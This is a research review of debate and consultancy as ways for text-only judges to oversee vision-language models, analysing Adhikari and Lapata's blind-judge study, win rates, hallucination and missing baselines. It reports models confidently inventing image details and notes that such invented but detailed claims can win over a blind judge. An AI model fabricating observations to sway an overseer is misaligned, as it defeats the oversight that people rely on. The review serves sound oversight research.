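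The questions come from MMMU and two other benchmarks. MME has yes-or-no questions on 14 kinds of perception and cognition task, such as whether a picture shows Python code. MathVista draws on 28 earlier datasets and tests mathematical reasoning about figures. One of its questions shows the graph of a function and asks whether its derivative is positive between 1 and 2. Adhikari and Lapata used the public validation sets and left out questions that require free-form answers.

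| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy of the four models | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 847 | 38–47% | 2,991 |
| MME | 2,374 | 70–83% | 4,058 |
| MathVista | 540 | 40–70% | 1,610 |

Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate model on all three benchmarks, and Molmo-O the least.

### From a disagreement to a debate

Each model first answers every question alone. The four models form six pairs, and each pair debates the questions its members answered differently. The same question can appear in several debates, so 3,761 questions produced 8,659 debates.

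When two models agree, there is no debate, even if both are wrong. On MME, the published accuracies and disagreement counts imply that Qwen2.5-VL got about 406 questions wrong and LLaVA-OneVision gave the same wrong answer to about 192 of them. A judge who heard only the debates between these two models would not hear about nearly half of Qwen2.5-VL's mistakes.

A debate has two rounds. In the first, each debater lists details it observes in the image that are relevant to the question, including the position, color and size of objects, and argues for its answer. In the second, each debater reads the first round, identifies where it disagrees with its opponent and replies with further observations. Each debater also gives a general description of the image, separate from its arguments.

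Consultancy uses the same questions, and the consultant also defends its own answer for two rounds. Adhikari and Lapata ran a consultancy with each member of a disagreeing pair, so there are about twice as many consultancies as debates.

The debaters were not very good at this. In one debate that Adhikari and Lapata reprint, the two Molmo models disagree about a map of hospital beds per million people, on which darker states have more beds. In the first round, one debater claims that Georgia is darker than New Jersey, and the other claims the opposite. In the second round, they swap claims. Neither acknowledges the change, and both still defend their original answers.

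### How the judge scores the arguments

The judge's prompt tells it to break each debater's case into premises, meaning individual claims offered in support of the answer. It rates every premise from 1 to 3 on three criteria:

- **Relevance:** whether the premise counts for or against the answer.
- **Acceptability:** whether the premise makes sense given common knowledge and agrees with the same debater's other premises.
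- **Credibility:** whether the premise gives plenty of detail. A premise based on the written description instead of the image should score low.

The judge keeps only the premises that score 3 on all three criteria, then checks whether each debater's remaining premises are consistent with that debater's own description of the image. A premise may add details missing from the description but may not contradict it. Finally, the judge explains which answer is more likely and gives its verdict.

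Adhikari and Lapata took these criteria from research on argument quality, where people assess essays and speeches. A judge can apply most of them without the image. For example, a text-only model can detect that a debater has called the same state both darker and lighter. Detecting whether a premise came from the image or from the description is much harder, since both reach the model as text.

The prompt also tells the judge that "debaters can only include premises that they observe from the image," but nothing in the protocol enforces this. In the hidden-passage debates, the judges received a similar assurance about verified quotations, but a program had checked those quotations.

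One reprinted judgment is about whether a picture has fewer gray cars than small metallic minivans. The first debater reports two gray cars and one minivan, and concludes that two is less than one. Its image description mentions only clouds and sky. The second debater also reports two gray cars, but says that one is a tandem bicycle and the other is the minivan. The judge sides with the second debater and answers no, largely because that debater's image description also mentions the bicycle.

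The judge didn't need to know what was in the picture, because both debaters' counts lead to the answer no. But it never mentions the first debater's arithmetic error in its explanation. It gives more weight to the first debater's failure to mention a bicycle, though it cannot know whether the picture contains one.

### Judge accuracy on the disagreement sets

Adhikari and Lapata report results for each model on all the questions where it disagreed with another model. The first column shows how often the model's own answer was right. The consultancy column appears to show the judge's accuracy with that model as consultant. The debate column shows the judge's accuracy in that model's debates.

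| Model | Own answers | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0% | 59.9% | 60.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Molmo-D | 37.7% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| Molmo-O | 30.7% | 46.5% | 59.3% |

Adhikari and Lapata conclude that debate consistently beats both consultancy and the individual models. It does so in every row, but by margins that vary a lot.

Debate's 28.6-point gain over Molmo-O's own answers comes mostly from adding a better model. When two models agree on a question, they are both right or both wrong, so their scores differ only because of the questions on which they disagree. The benchmark scores therefore imply that Molmo-O's opponents were right in roughly 54 to 56 percent of its debates. Someone who always chose the opponent's answer would have scored within about 3 to 6 points of the judge.

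The figure is a range because Adhikari and Lapata do not say how they averaged over the three benchmarks. MME makes up 47 percent of the total if every debate counts equally, and a third if every benchmark does.

Debate was 5.5 points more accurate than the answers of Qwen2.5-VL, the best debater, so the judge did better than it would have by always trusting that model. These debates cover the roughly 37 percent of questions in Qwen2.5-VL's three pairings where it disagreed with its partner. Replacing its answers with the judge's verdicts on those questions would raise its accuracy over all the questions by about 2 points.

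Debate scored only 0.6 points higher than consultancy with Qwen2.5-VL. Adhikari and Lapata report no confidence intervals, but Qwen2.5-VL took part in about 4,200 debates, which would give each score a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points if the debates were independent. Many of them share a question, so the real margin is larger. A supervisor who already knew which model was best could have consulted that model alone and done about as well.

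However, a supervisor may not know which model is best, and Adhikari and Lapata did not assume that the judge knew the models' accuracy in advance. The judge scored about the same in every row of the debate column, whereas its accuracy in consultancy varied by 13 points depending on the consultant. Debate's clearest advantage in this experiment is that it protects a supervisor who might otherwise have consulted Molmo-O.

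### Chance, third answers and the judge's own knowledge

A judge that picks a debater at random scores 50 percent on MME, but less on multiple-choice questions, where both debaters may be wrong.

The four models' own answers in the table are correct about 42 percent of the time on average, which is roughly what a judge would score by picking a debater at random. The judge averaged about 59 percent, clearly better than chance, but this doesn't show that it learned the answer from the debaters' observations.

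On multiple-choice questions, the judge may reject both debaters and choose another option. Since at most one debater can be right, an average debater accuracy of 42 percent means that one of them was right in about 84 percent of debates and neither was right in the other 16 percent. The latter were all multiple-choice debates, so in roughly three out of ten multiple-choice debates the judge could be right only by choosing an answer that neither debater had defended.

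A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model can sometimes do that. It can probably solve the saccharin question, for instance, and it would get credit even if both debaters had talked nonsense. Adhikari and Lapata do not report how often the judge chose a third answer or how often that answer was right. They also did not test the judge on the questions alone, which would have shown how well it answers without the debate.

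They find that the judge adds "significant value" on MMMU, where all four debaters do badly. This could be because debate helps most when the debaters are unsure, or because a larger model with more academic knowledge is correcting smaller ones. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since the judge's own knowledge is likely to matter most on MMMU.

The MME results are less vulnerable to this problem, because the judge has no third option and many of the questions are about simple perception. Adhikari and Lapata single out the MME debates between Molmo-O and Qwen2.5-VL as a case in which the protocols made the results worse. The two models disagreed on 670 questions, and the published accuracies imply that Qwen2.5-VL was right on about 73 percent of them. The judge could have matched that accuracy by always siding with Qwen2.5-VL, but Molmo-O persuaded it to accept enough wrong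 answers that it scored lower.

It is also hard to tell which part of the protocol helped the judge. Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and then the arguments to see what each contributed. Adhikari and Lapata report no similar test, such as giving the judge the two descriptions without the debate, or dropping the scoring procedure. The judge also wrote more when judging debates, averaging 728 to 757 tokens compared with 576 to 616 in consultancy, so some of its improvement may come from reasoning for longer.

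### Win rates

A judge should believe a model more often when the model is more often right. To test whether this happened, Adhikari and Lapata compared each model's accuracy with its win rate, which is the share of its debates or consultancies in which the judge chose its answer. They call a model "deceptive" if it wins more often than it is right and "evasive" if it is right but fails to persuade. Since the roles are sincere, a "deceptive" model may just be mistaken and convincing.

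In debate, win rates rose with accuracy, and a line fitted to the results came close to the ideal in which the two are equal. LLaVA-OneVision was an exception, winning less often on the benchmarks where it was more accurate. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL persuaded the judge much more often than it was right. Adhikari and Lapata found no evasive models under either protocol.

The consultancy result agrees with the hidden-passage experiments, where judges also tended to believe whoever was talking to them. The debate result is harder to interpret because part of it follows from the rules. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one debater wins and exactly one is right, so the two win rates must add up to 100 percent, and so must the two accuracies. The average win rate therefore equals the average accuracy, however badly the judge chooses. This isn't true of consultancy, where a judge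 can believe every consultant.

The higher win rates of more accurate models are still informative, but win rates can match accuracy even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Qwen2.5-VL was right in about 69 percent of its MME debates. A judge that awarded it 69 percent of those debates at random would match its accuracy but pick the right answer only 57 percent of the time.

### When a detailed description is wrong

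Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model that hallucinates things that aren't in the image can lead the judge to a false conclusion. They suggest that future protocols could give the judge partial access to the image or tie the arguments more closely to visual evidence.

The scoring procedure offers limited protection against this, because it compares each debater's argument only with that debater's own description. A model that mistakes a tandem bicycle for a motorcycle will probably write "motorcycle" in both, and the judge will find them consistent. The check works best when a model contradicts itself, as the Molmo models did about the hospital map. More capable models should contradict themselves less often, even when they have misread the image, so the check may become less useful as debaters improve.

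The credibility score could make things worse, because more detailed premises score higher. A debater that invents a license plate number gives more detail than one that says the plate is too blurry to read. The judge discards any premise that scores below 3 on credibility, so it could throw out the honest observation and keep the invented one.

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* that this preference for detail is common among models that judge answers about images. In one example, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first correctly said that the name wasn't visible, while the second invented a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the second answer, although the same model, when asked directly, recognized that the picture didn't show a name.

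To measure this, Zou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and asked GPT-4o which answer in each pair was more informative, leaving correctness aside. They then compared a judge's accuracy in two situations:

informativeness bias = (accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer) − (accuracy when people preferred the less informative one)

An unbiased judge would have a bias score of about zero. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o scored 59 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41. Longer answers tend to be more informative, so Zou and colleagues repeated the test with answers of equal length. The bias shrank to 45 points for GPT-4o and 34 for Gemini. Length therefore explains only part of it.

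Without the image, GPT-4o's agreement with people's preferences on the same benchmark fell from 66.5 to 65.5 percent, and none of the six judges tested lost more than 3 points. The judges had apparently been making little use of the image. But the bias toward informative answers grew stronger without it.

That last result is the most relevant to a text-only judge, though the comparison isn't exact. The judges read two finished answers with no debate, and a human ranking may reward helpfulness as well as truth. In a debate, the opponent can at least object that there is no name on the bench. The judge must then choose between conflicting claims, and it has been prompted to prefer the more detailed account.

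### Training on the judge's reasoning

Adhikari and Lapata also used the judge's verdicts as training data. After each debate or consultancy, Qwen32B, which had not seen the image, turned the verdict into a short explanation of the answer, called a reasoning trace. Its instructions were to write "as if you can see the image" and not to mention the debaters. For the umbrella question, it wrote that the blue umbrella is directly below the black one and partly hidden by it.

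They then fine-tuned four vision-language models to produce these traces from the image and the question. Two of the models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, had not taken part in the debates. For each test, they trained on traces from two of the benchmarks and measured accuracy on the third. The table shows each model's accuracy before training, after training on consultancy traces and after training on debate traces, in that order.

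| Model | MMMU | MME | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.5 / 33.3 / 36.6 | 69.1 / 59.3 / 75.4 | 33.7 / 37.6 / 44.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 46.4 / 47.2 / 49.4 | 74.6 / 84.9 / 85.4 | 68.5 / 69.4 / 70.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 44.5 / 49.9 / 51.1 | 77.5 / 88.5 / 87.8 | 56.7 / 47.6 / 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.6 / 51.1 / 51.9 | 82.9 / 87.5 / 87.4 | 70.3 / 58.5 / 71.5 |

Debate traces improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, but Qwen2-VL lost 3.7 points on MathVista. They did better than consultancy traces in 10 of the 12.

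Adhikari and Lapata write that both protocols improve on the original models, but consultancy traces lowered accuracy in four cases. LLaVA-1.5 lost almost 10 points on MME, and Qwen2.5-VL lost nearly 12 on MathVista. Adhikari and Lapata were more direct in their May 2025 preprint, where they conceded that consultancy traces were not good enough to help LLaVA-1.5.

The published paper's combined score obscures some drops in accuracy. It matches an average weighted by the number of questions, which gives MME 63 percent of the weight. On that score, training on consultancy traces raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 73.0 to 75.2 percent. With the three benchmarks weighted equally, its accuracy fell from 66.6 to 65.7 percent.

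The training data for the MMMU test also changed between the two versions. The preprint used only MathVista traces, because models that also trained on MME's yes-or-no questions tended to ignore the multiple-choice options. The published version used both. After training on debate traces, LLaVA-OneVision scored 51.1 percent on MMMU in the preprint and 49.4 percent in the published paper. Differences of a point or two between protocols are therefore about as large as the effect of changing the training setup.

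It isn't clear why the traces help. Adhikari and Lapata used a trace from every debate, whether or not the judge was right, so about four in ten of the debate traces must support a wrong answer. Models trained on them still improved on new questions, by up to 10.8 points on MME. The models may have learned to look for evidence before answering, which they could learn even from a trace with the wrong conclusion. Training a control group on explanations written by a single sighted model, with no debate or judge, would help separate that effect from the value of the verdicts.

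A supervisor's errors matter more than a single accuracy figure suggests when its verdicts are used for training. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* compares a model acting as judge to a learned reward model, since optimizing against an imperfect stand-in makes the trained model worse at the real task. In these debates, a convincing description of something that isn't in the picture can win and then enter the training data as an observation. The benchmark scores still rose, but they don't measure whether the fine-tuned models describe images more accurately or just more confidently.

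### Earlier and later debates about images

Adhikari and Lapata write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to investigate debate in multimodal settings and whether it could let blind models supervise sighted ones. The claim to be first in multimodal settings is too broad. *AI safety via debate* included an image experiment in 2018, and *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a forum post, describes work meant to improve on it. In these experiments the debaters select pixels, and the judge is a weak image classifier that sees only those pixels. Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on MMMU in 2024, with a judge that saw the image, and let debaters choose which answer to defend.

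The second half is better supported, because neither of those designs has vision-language models describe an image to a judge that must rely on their words. As of late 2026, no later experiment appears to have repeated this part of the design, so the direct evidence on it comes from one study of small models.

Many other papers study debates about images, but most aim to get better answers from a group of models, so they have no reason to hide the image from the judge. *iMAD* (2025) includes the image in all its prompts for image questions. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) first instructs the judge to read the image itself and treat the debate only as auxiliary evidence.

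*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compares several forms of debate on text and image tasks. Collaborative debates, in which models revise their answers after reading each other's, consistently did better than adversarial ones, and the difference was larger on image tasks. This is a reason to doubt that adversarial debate is the best way to combine several models' views of an image. It is weaker evidence about oversight, where the supervisor may not be able to assume that the models are cooperating.

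*WISE* (Cherian, Lohit and Peng, 2026) describes the most similar system. Models called solvers see the image, describe it and propose an answer. Other models, some of which may be text-only, rate each solution as correct, incorrect or uncertain. A text-only orchestrator, which never sees the problem, turns their feedback into questions for the solvers. In one example, the solvers must work out how many pieces result from cutting a folded ribbon, and the orchestrator asks one of them to look again and recount the places where the cut crosses the ribbon.

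Besides picking a winner, a blind supervisor can usefully send a sighted model back to the image. Cherian and colleagues report improvements of 2 to 7 percent over earlier methods on three benchmarks. But their models cooperate, and a statistical procedure combines the ratings into a final answer, so the result doesn't show how well a text-only judge can choose between two opposed accounts of a picture.

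*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026) does use opposed roles. Its system, ScamCourt, trains one model to argue that a video is a scam and another to defend the video, and a third model judges the debate. The system checks the debaters' text quotations and their references to video frames, a safeguard that Adhikari and Lapata's judge lacked.

*Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a negative result for a system that didn't use debate. A vision model captioned a video frame without seeing the claim under test, and a text-only model with 3 billion parameters then decided whether the caption supported the claim. This separation stopped the vision model from just agreeing with the claim, but the text-only model was an unreliable judge. It rejected one claim because the caption didn't repeat a timestamp, and another because the claim mentioned a squirrel where the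 caption had "squirrel character." Small changes to the prompt made it switch between accepting everything and rejecting everything.

Adhikari and Lapata's judge makes a similar comparison when it checks premises against descriptions. It is about ten times larger and is trained to reason, so it is probably steadier. But they report results for only one judge and one prompt, so it is unclear how much their accuracy figures depend on either.

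## How many image questions can be answered without the image

To measure how much debates help a judge that cannot see the images, we need a question-only baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when it gets only the question and answer options. If the judge gets 60 percent of the questions right after reading the debates but would have gotten 58 percent right from the questions alone, the debates raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

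Some questions about images can be answered without the image, either from their wording or from general knowledge. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) collects examples from popular benchmarks, including one that asks for the shape of "the round dirt circle" and another that asks for the capital of Nebraska.

The answer options can also help a model answer without the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reprints an MMMU question about a figure showing the five stages of a bacteriophage infection. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image but correctly chose the only option that listed the stages in their usual order.

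A model may also have seen the question during training. On one question that seemed to require the image, 16 of 22 language models answered correctly without it. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* treats this as a sign of memorization, although the models could also have chosen that answer just because it sounded likely.

### Early measurements on MMMU

In the original MMMU paper, Yue and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without the images. It got 34.9 percent right on the validation set, compared with 22.1 percent for random choice and 56.8 percent for GPT-4V, which saw the images. On the larger test set, GPT-4's accuracy varied widely by subject, with 53.0 percent in the humanities and social sciences and 28.5 percent in business.

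A few months later, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reported results for the same vision-language models with and without the images, again on the MMMU validation set:

| Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 45.1% | 53.6% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 39.4% | 44.4% |
| Sphinx-X-MoE | 43.6% | 44.8% |

The images raised GPT-4V's score on MMMU by only 8.5 points. They raised it by 52 points on MMBench, a benchmark of mostly natural images, so the small gain on MMMU is due in large part to its questions.

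Text-only scores also depend on the prompt. Qwen1.5-72B, a text-only model, scored 21.4 percent on MMMU when it got just the questions and 42.4 percent when the prompt also contained two worked examples. The examples made models less likely to refuse and more likely to answer in a format the scoring program could read. A judge may therefore score low on the questions alone because it declined to guess, even if it had some idea of the answer.

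The paper's evidence of memorization is that, without images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 17.9 points higher than Mixtral-8x7B, the language model it was built from. This suggests that its multimodal training data included benchmark questions. But Mixtral's own score rose 9.4 points with the two worked examples, so about half of the difference may come from refusals and formatting.

### How MMMU-Pro filters out answerable questions

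Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, partly to remove questions that can be answered without the image. They gave each MMMU question to four open text-only models ten times and required an answer even when a model's response was that it needed the image. They dropped a question if at least three of the four models answered it correctly more than five times.

The researchers sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 for each of the 30 subjects. Human experts, with help from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, then increased the number of options from four to ten to make guessing harder. They also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, which left 1,730. A second version shows each question inside a screenshot or photograph, so the model has to read the question from the image as well.

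Random guessing scores 24.9 percent on the four-option version and 12.8 percent on the version with up to ten options. GPT-4o's accuracy with images fell from 64.7 to 54.0 percent when the number of options increased.

The filter is fairly lenient, since a question stays in even if two of the four models get it right every time. It also reflects what open models knew in 2024, and a stronger model may be able to answer many of the questions they couldn't.

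### Frontier models without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on MMMU-Pro with the images removed. They describe each question as having four options, so guessing would get about 25 percent right.

| Model | Right without images | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 829 of 1,730 | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 858 of 1,730 | 49.6% | 68.0% |
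| Gemini 3 Pro | 772 of 1,730 | 44.6% | 81.0% |

All three models scored higher without images on the filtered benchmark than GPT-4 had on the original one. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may know more of the answers or refuse more often.

The two accuracy columns may not be directly comparable. Asadi and colleagues refer at one point to the models' "reported original accuracies", which may mean that the figures with images are official MMMU-Pro scores. Those scores average the ten-option and screenshot versions, which are harder than the four-option one, so they would understate what the images add.

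Across six benchmarks, the models kept an average of 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy without the images. This ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scored 80 percent with the images and guessed at random among four options without them would still keep 31 percent of its accuracy.

The models also described images that nobody had given them. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent pictures and counted how often a model answered without expressing doubt or mentioning that the picture was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate and a crowd of exactly 98 people. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding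 a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

If a multimodal judge doesn't get the image and imagines one, it may favor the debater whose description happens to match what it imagined. The experimenter should therefore tell the judge plainly that it has no image.

However, telling a model that the image is missing can lower its question-only score. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy fell in 23 of the 30 subjects and rose in five. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model acting as if it has the image uses patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess, but they did not identify the mechanism.

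A debate judge usually knows that it lacks the image, so the baseline prompt should also state that the image is missing. But reading two detailed descriptions might lead the judge to answer as if it could see the image, and some of its improvement over the baseline would then come from clues in the question rather than from the debate. An experimenter could measure the baseline both with and without that statement in the prompt and use the higher score, which gives the more cautious estimate of what debate adds.

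### The gap-recovered formula

The gap-recovered measure from Khan and colleagues' hidden-passage debates works for images too. Let P be the judge's accuracy under the protocol, Q its question-only accuracy and S its accuracy with the image. Then:

G = (P − Q) / (S − Q)

G is 0 if the debate adds nothing and 1 if it is as useful as seeing the image. It is negative if the judge would have done better without the debate.

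Suppose a judge scores 60 percent after debates and 80 percent with the image. If Q is 50 percent, G is 10/30, or one third. If Q is 58 percent, G is 2/22, or one eleventh, even though the debates and verdicts could be the same in both cases.

Q therefore needs to be measured precisely. With 400 questions, a score of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points. Even if P and S were exactly 60 and 80 percent, G would drop from 43 to 20 percent as Q rose from 45 to 55 percent.

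G becomes almost meaningless when the image barely helps. In *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about groups of people that also supplies transcripts, removing the images lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.9 points. With a gap that small, a one-point error in P would change G by more than half. *ASTERISM* (2026), which tests models on questions about several images, uses a similar ratio. It reports the median for all 23 models and a separate median for the 15 that gain at least 10 points from the images.

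The number of options affects the gap as well. Suppose a judge knows the answer to 30 percent of the questions from the text alone and to 80 percent with the image, and guesses evenly on the rest. Its scores would be:

| Options | Chance | Question only (Q) | With the image (S) | Gap (S − Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 65% | 90% | 25 points |
| 4 | 25% | 47.5% | 85% | 37.5 points |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 82% | 45 points |

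The judge knows the same amount in every row, but with fewer options more of its guesses are right by chance, which narrows the gap. Cutting questions to two options, as Kenton and colleagues did for their assigned debates, therefore makes the effect of a protocol harder to detect. Debates between sincere debaters can keep all ten options because each debater defends its own answer.

### A judge needs a score with the image

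A text-only model has no S because it cannot take the image as input. An experimenter can still report P − Q, the number of points debate adds, but not how much of the missing information this represents.

A sighted debater's accuracy is a poor substitute for S. In Adhikari and Lapata's study, the best debater, Qwen2.5-VL, was right on 55.0 percent of the questions it debated, and the judge was right on 60.5 percent. If Q were 40, using the debater's accuracy as S would give a G of 137 percent. The judge would seem to have recovered more information than the image contained, when it may just have reasoned better than the debater.

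Testing a related multimodal model without images may also be a poor substitute for testing the judge itself, since multimodal training changes how a model handles text. For example, on MMMU without images, Gemini Pro Vision scored 3.5 points lower than the text-only Gemini Pro, while GPT-4V scored 3.9 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo.

Withholding the image from a multimodal judge solves this because the same model can then supply P, Q and S. *The Cost of Language* (2026) includes a small comparison like this, without debate. On 79 selected questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the correct answer 93.7 percent of the time with the image and 48.1 percent without it. The runs with and without the image also used different reasoning settings and output length limits, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image, according to the paper. A debate experiment should use the same settings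 and limits for all three scores.

### The baseline missing from the blind-judge study

Adhikari and Lapata do not report how accurately their judge answers from the question alone, in either the main text or the appendices. The "Baseline" column in their main results gives the debaters' own accuracy before the debate. They claim that blind models can supervise sighted ones, but without the judge's question-only accuracy, readers cannot tell how much the judge learned from the debaters.

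The judge's accuracy averaged about 59 percent. Random choice among all the options would have scored roughly 37 to 41 percent, assuming that every debate counts equally, the MMMU questions had four options, and guessing on MathVista scores between 25 and 50 percent. The debates added 19 points if the judge would have scored 40 percent from the questions alone and 9 points if it would have scored 50 percent, and nothing in the paper rules out either score.

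Text-only scores from other studies can't replace the missing data, because the debates covered only questions on which two models disagreed. Both debaters probably choose the same answer when a question's text reveals it, which would exclude that question. That would make Q lower on the disagreement sets than on the full benchmarks. But the judge may know answers that the smaller debaters don't.

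Text-only scores support the suspicion that the judge's own knowledge helped it most on MMMU. Without images, Qwen1.5-72B scored 42.4 percent on MMMU in 2024, about 20 points above chance, but only 26.3 percent on MathVista, about 8 points above chance.

The missing test would take little compute, because the judge would have to answer at most 3,761 questions, compared with the 8,659 debates it read. The judge should be allowed to reason at similar length, and the researchers should score it on the same disagreement sets, counting a question once for each debate in which it appears.

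A second baseline would give the judge the question and the two debaters' answers, but no descriptions or arguments. The answers alone can help the judge, since they come from models that saw the image and can narrow ten options to two. Without this test, an experimenter might credit the arguments with information that came from the answers alone.

The missing baseline limits what either score shows about a judge's ability to learn from descriptions of an image. Debate and consultancy can still be compared, because both used the same judge and questions.

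### Choosing questions for a blind-judge test

A good set of questions has a low Q and a high S for the judge in the experiment. On *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark modeled on MMMU, Gemini 3 Flash scored 20.4 percent without the images but only 45.2 percent with them, so most of its errors in a blind-judge test would have causes other than the missing image. The gap is wider in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), where models scored 34 to 61 points lower on the basic questions without the images.

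The usual approach is to remove questions that a model can answer from the text. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark about videos that present data, had Gemini 3 Flash try each question once without the video and discarded the ones it got right. When questions have four options, this also discards about a quarter of the questions that do need the video, because the model guesses them correctly.

Asadi and colleagues lost more questions this way. They removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of their three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730. But if three models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 58 percent of the time, so the procedure would discard more than half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. Repeated attempts, as in MMMU-Pro, reduce this waste, since a model that guesses afresh each time will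 be right on more than five of ten attempts for only about 2 percent of four-option questions.

Filtering can also mislead the judge. If a model always picks the most plausible answer, removing the questions it gets right leaves only those whose most plausible answer is wrong. A blind judge that relies on plausibility will then score below chance, and a debater defending the plausible answer will have an unfair advantage. Experimenters should measure Q again after filtering, preferably with a new run, because the run used to remove questions will underestimate Q on those that remain.

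Pairing images prevents a judge from beating chance by using the question alone. The experimenter asks the same question about two pictures with opposite answers, such as one photograph in which the blue umbrella is under the black one and another in which they are side by side. A judge that gives the same answer to identical text gets exactly one of the two right, so its question-only accuracy is 50 percent regardless of its prior knowledge. Any consistent improvement on that score has to come from what the debaters tell it.

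Pairing works less well for college-level questions, where it may be hard to find a second image that fits the same options. Rewording can help with these questions. For example, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* suggests asking for the capital of the area highlighted in the image instead of the capital of Nebraska. Using new, unpublished questions would also ensure that the judge hasn't memorized the answers.

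Even new questions can follow patterns that a model could learn. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it beat frontier multimodal models, as well as radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Anyone who trains a judge on debates from a benchmark should therefore measure Q again after training, because the judge may have become better at guessing the answers without improving at judging debates.

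Training can also lower Q. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method that teaches models not to answer when the image is missing or belongs to another question. The method reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88 percent to 3–18 percent. That is desirable in a medical assistant, but a judge trained this way could score close to zero on the question-only test even if it could answer many of the questions correctly when required to guess. The experimenter would have to require a guess, because otherwise a debate that only got the judge to answer would appear to have given it new information.

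## Text-only models given descriptions by a cooperating sighted model

A blind judge can get the umbrella question wrong because the descriptions leave out where the umbrellas are, or because they are clear but false. Both problems lower the judge's score, so they are hard to tell apart in a debate experiment.

Several research groups, mostly hoping to avoid the cost of training large multimodal models, have paired a vision-language model that describes an image with a text-only model that reasons about the description. With no opponent, both models work toward the right answer. The describer still makes mistakes, but it has no incentive to mislead, so these experiments come close to measuring how much of the information in an image its description preserves.

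### The same model with the image, a description or neither

In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the describer and used GPT-4o, restricted to text, as the main reasoner. Because GPT-4o can also read images, all three scores needed for the gap-recovered formula come from the same model.

Only the describer starts with the question and the image, so the reasoner depends on it even for the wording of the question. The two models converse for up to five turns, in which the reasoner may ask follow-up questions, and then the describer gives the final answer. In a single-turn version, the describer sends one message and the reasoner answers. This version is closer to a blind judge's position, because the model that answers cannot see the image.

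| GPT-4o receives | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.9% | 29.4% | 30.9% | 28.8% |
| One description | 64.0% | 48.3% | 67.2% | 31.0% |
| A conversation | 64.6% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 32.8% |
| The image | 68.3% | 56.7% | 65.6% | 36.4% |
| Gap recovered by one description | 78% | 69% | 105% | 29% |

On MMMU and MMMU-Pro, a single message from Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives GPT-4o more than two thirds of the benefit of seeing the image. GPT-4o can't just be copying Qwen's answers, since Qwen alone scored 54.0 percent on MMMU and 39.8 percent on MMMU-Pro.

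The other two columns are harder to interpret. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone scored 65.1 percent, almost the same as GPT-4o with the image, so GPT-4o's sighted score is a poor upper bound. MathVision's problems come from mathematics competitions, and their diagrams may be hard to put into words, but the describer is also weak there, scoring lower with the image than GPT-4o did without it. The gap is also only 7.6 points, too small for a reliable percentage.

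In an example from Huang and colleagues, the models must identify a plant from a botanical illustration. Working alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the grass family. As the describer, it reported long, narrow leaves and said the species was "likely aquatic or semi-aquatic". The reasoner noted that the leaves fit both grasses and sedges, and correctly chose sedges because it accepted the describer's guess about the plant's habitat.

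Huang and colleagues' headline result is that DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, beats GPT-4o on three of the four benchmarks when it has a describer. This is weaker evidence about descriptions because, on MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6 percent from the questions alone, already ahead of GPT-4o with the images. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the informative comparison would be with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that could see, which doesn't exist.

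They also discarded some of the questions they generated for training the describer. GPT-4o played both roles in up to eight conversations per question, and they dropped the question if none reached the right answer. They attribute most of these failures to visual information too complex or abstract to convey in text. The discarded questions would be a good place to look for images that text can't adequately describe.

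### Systems without a matching sighted model

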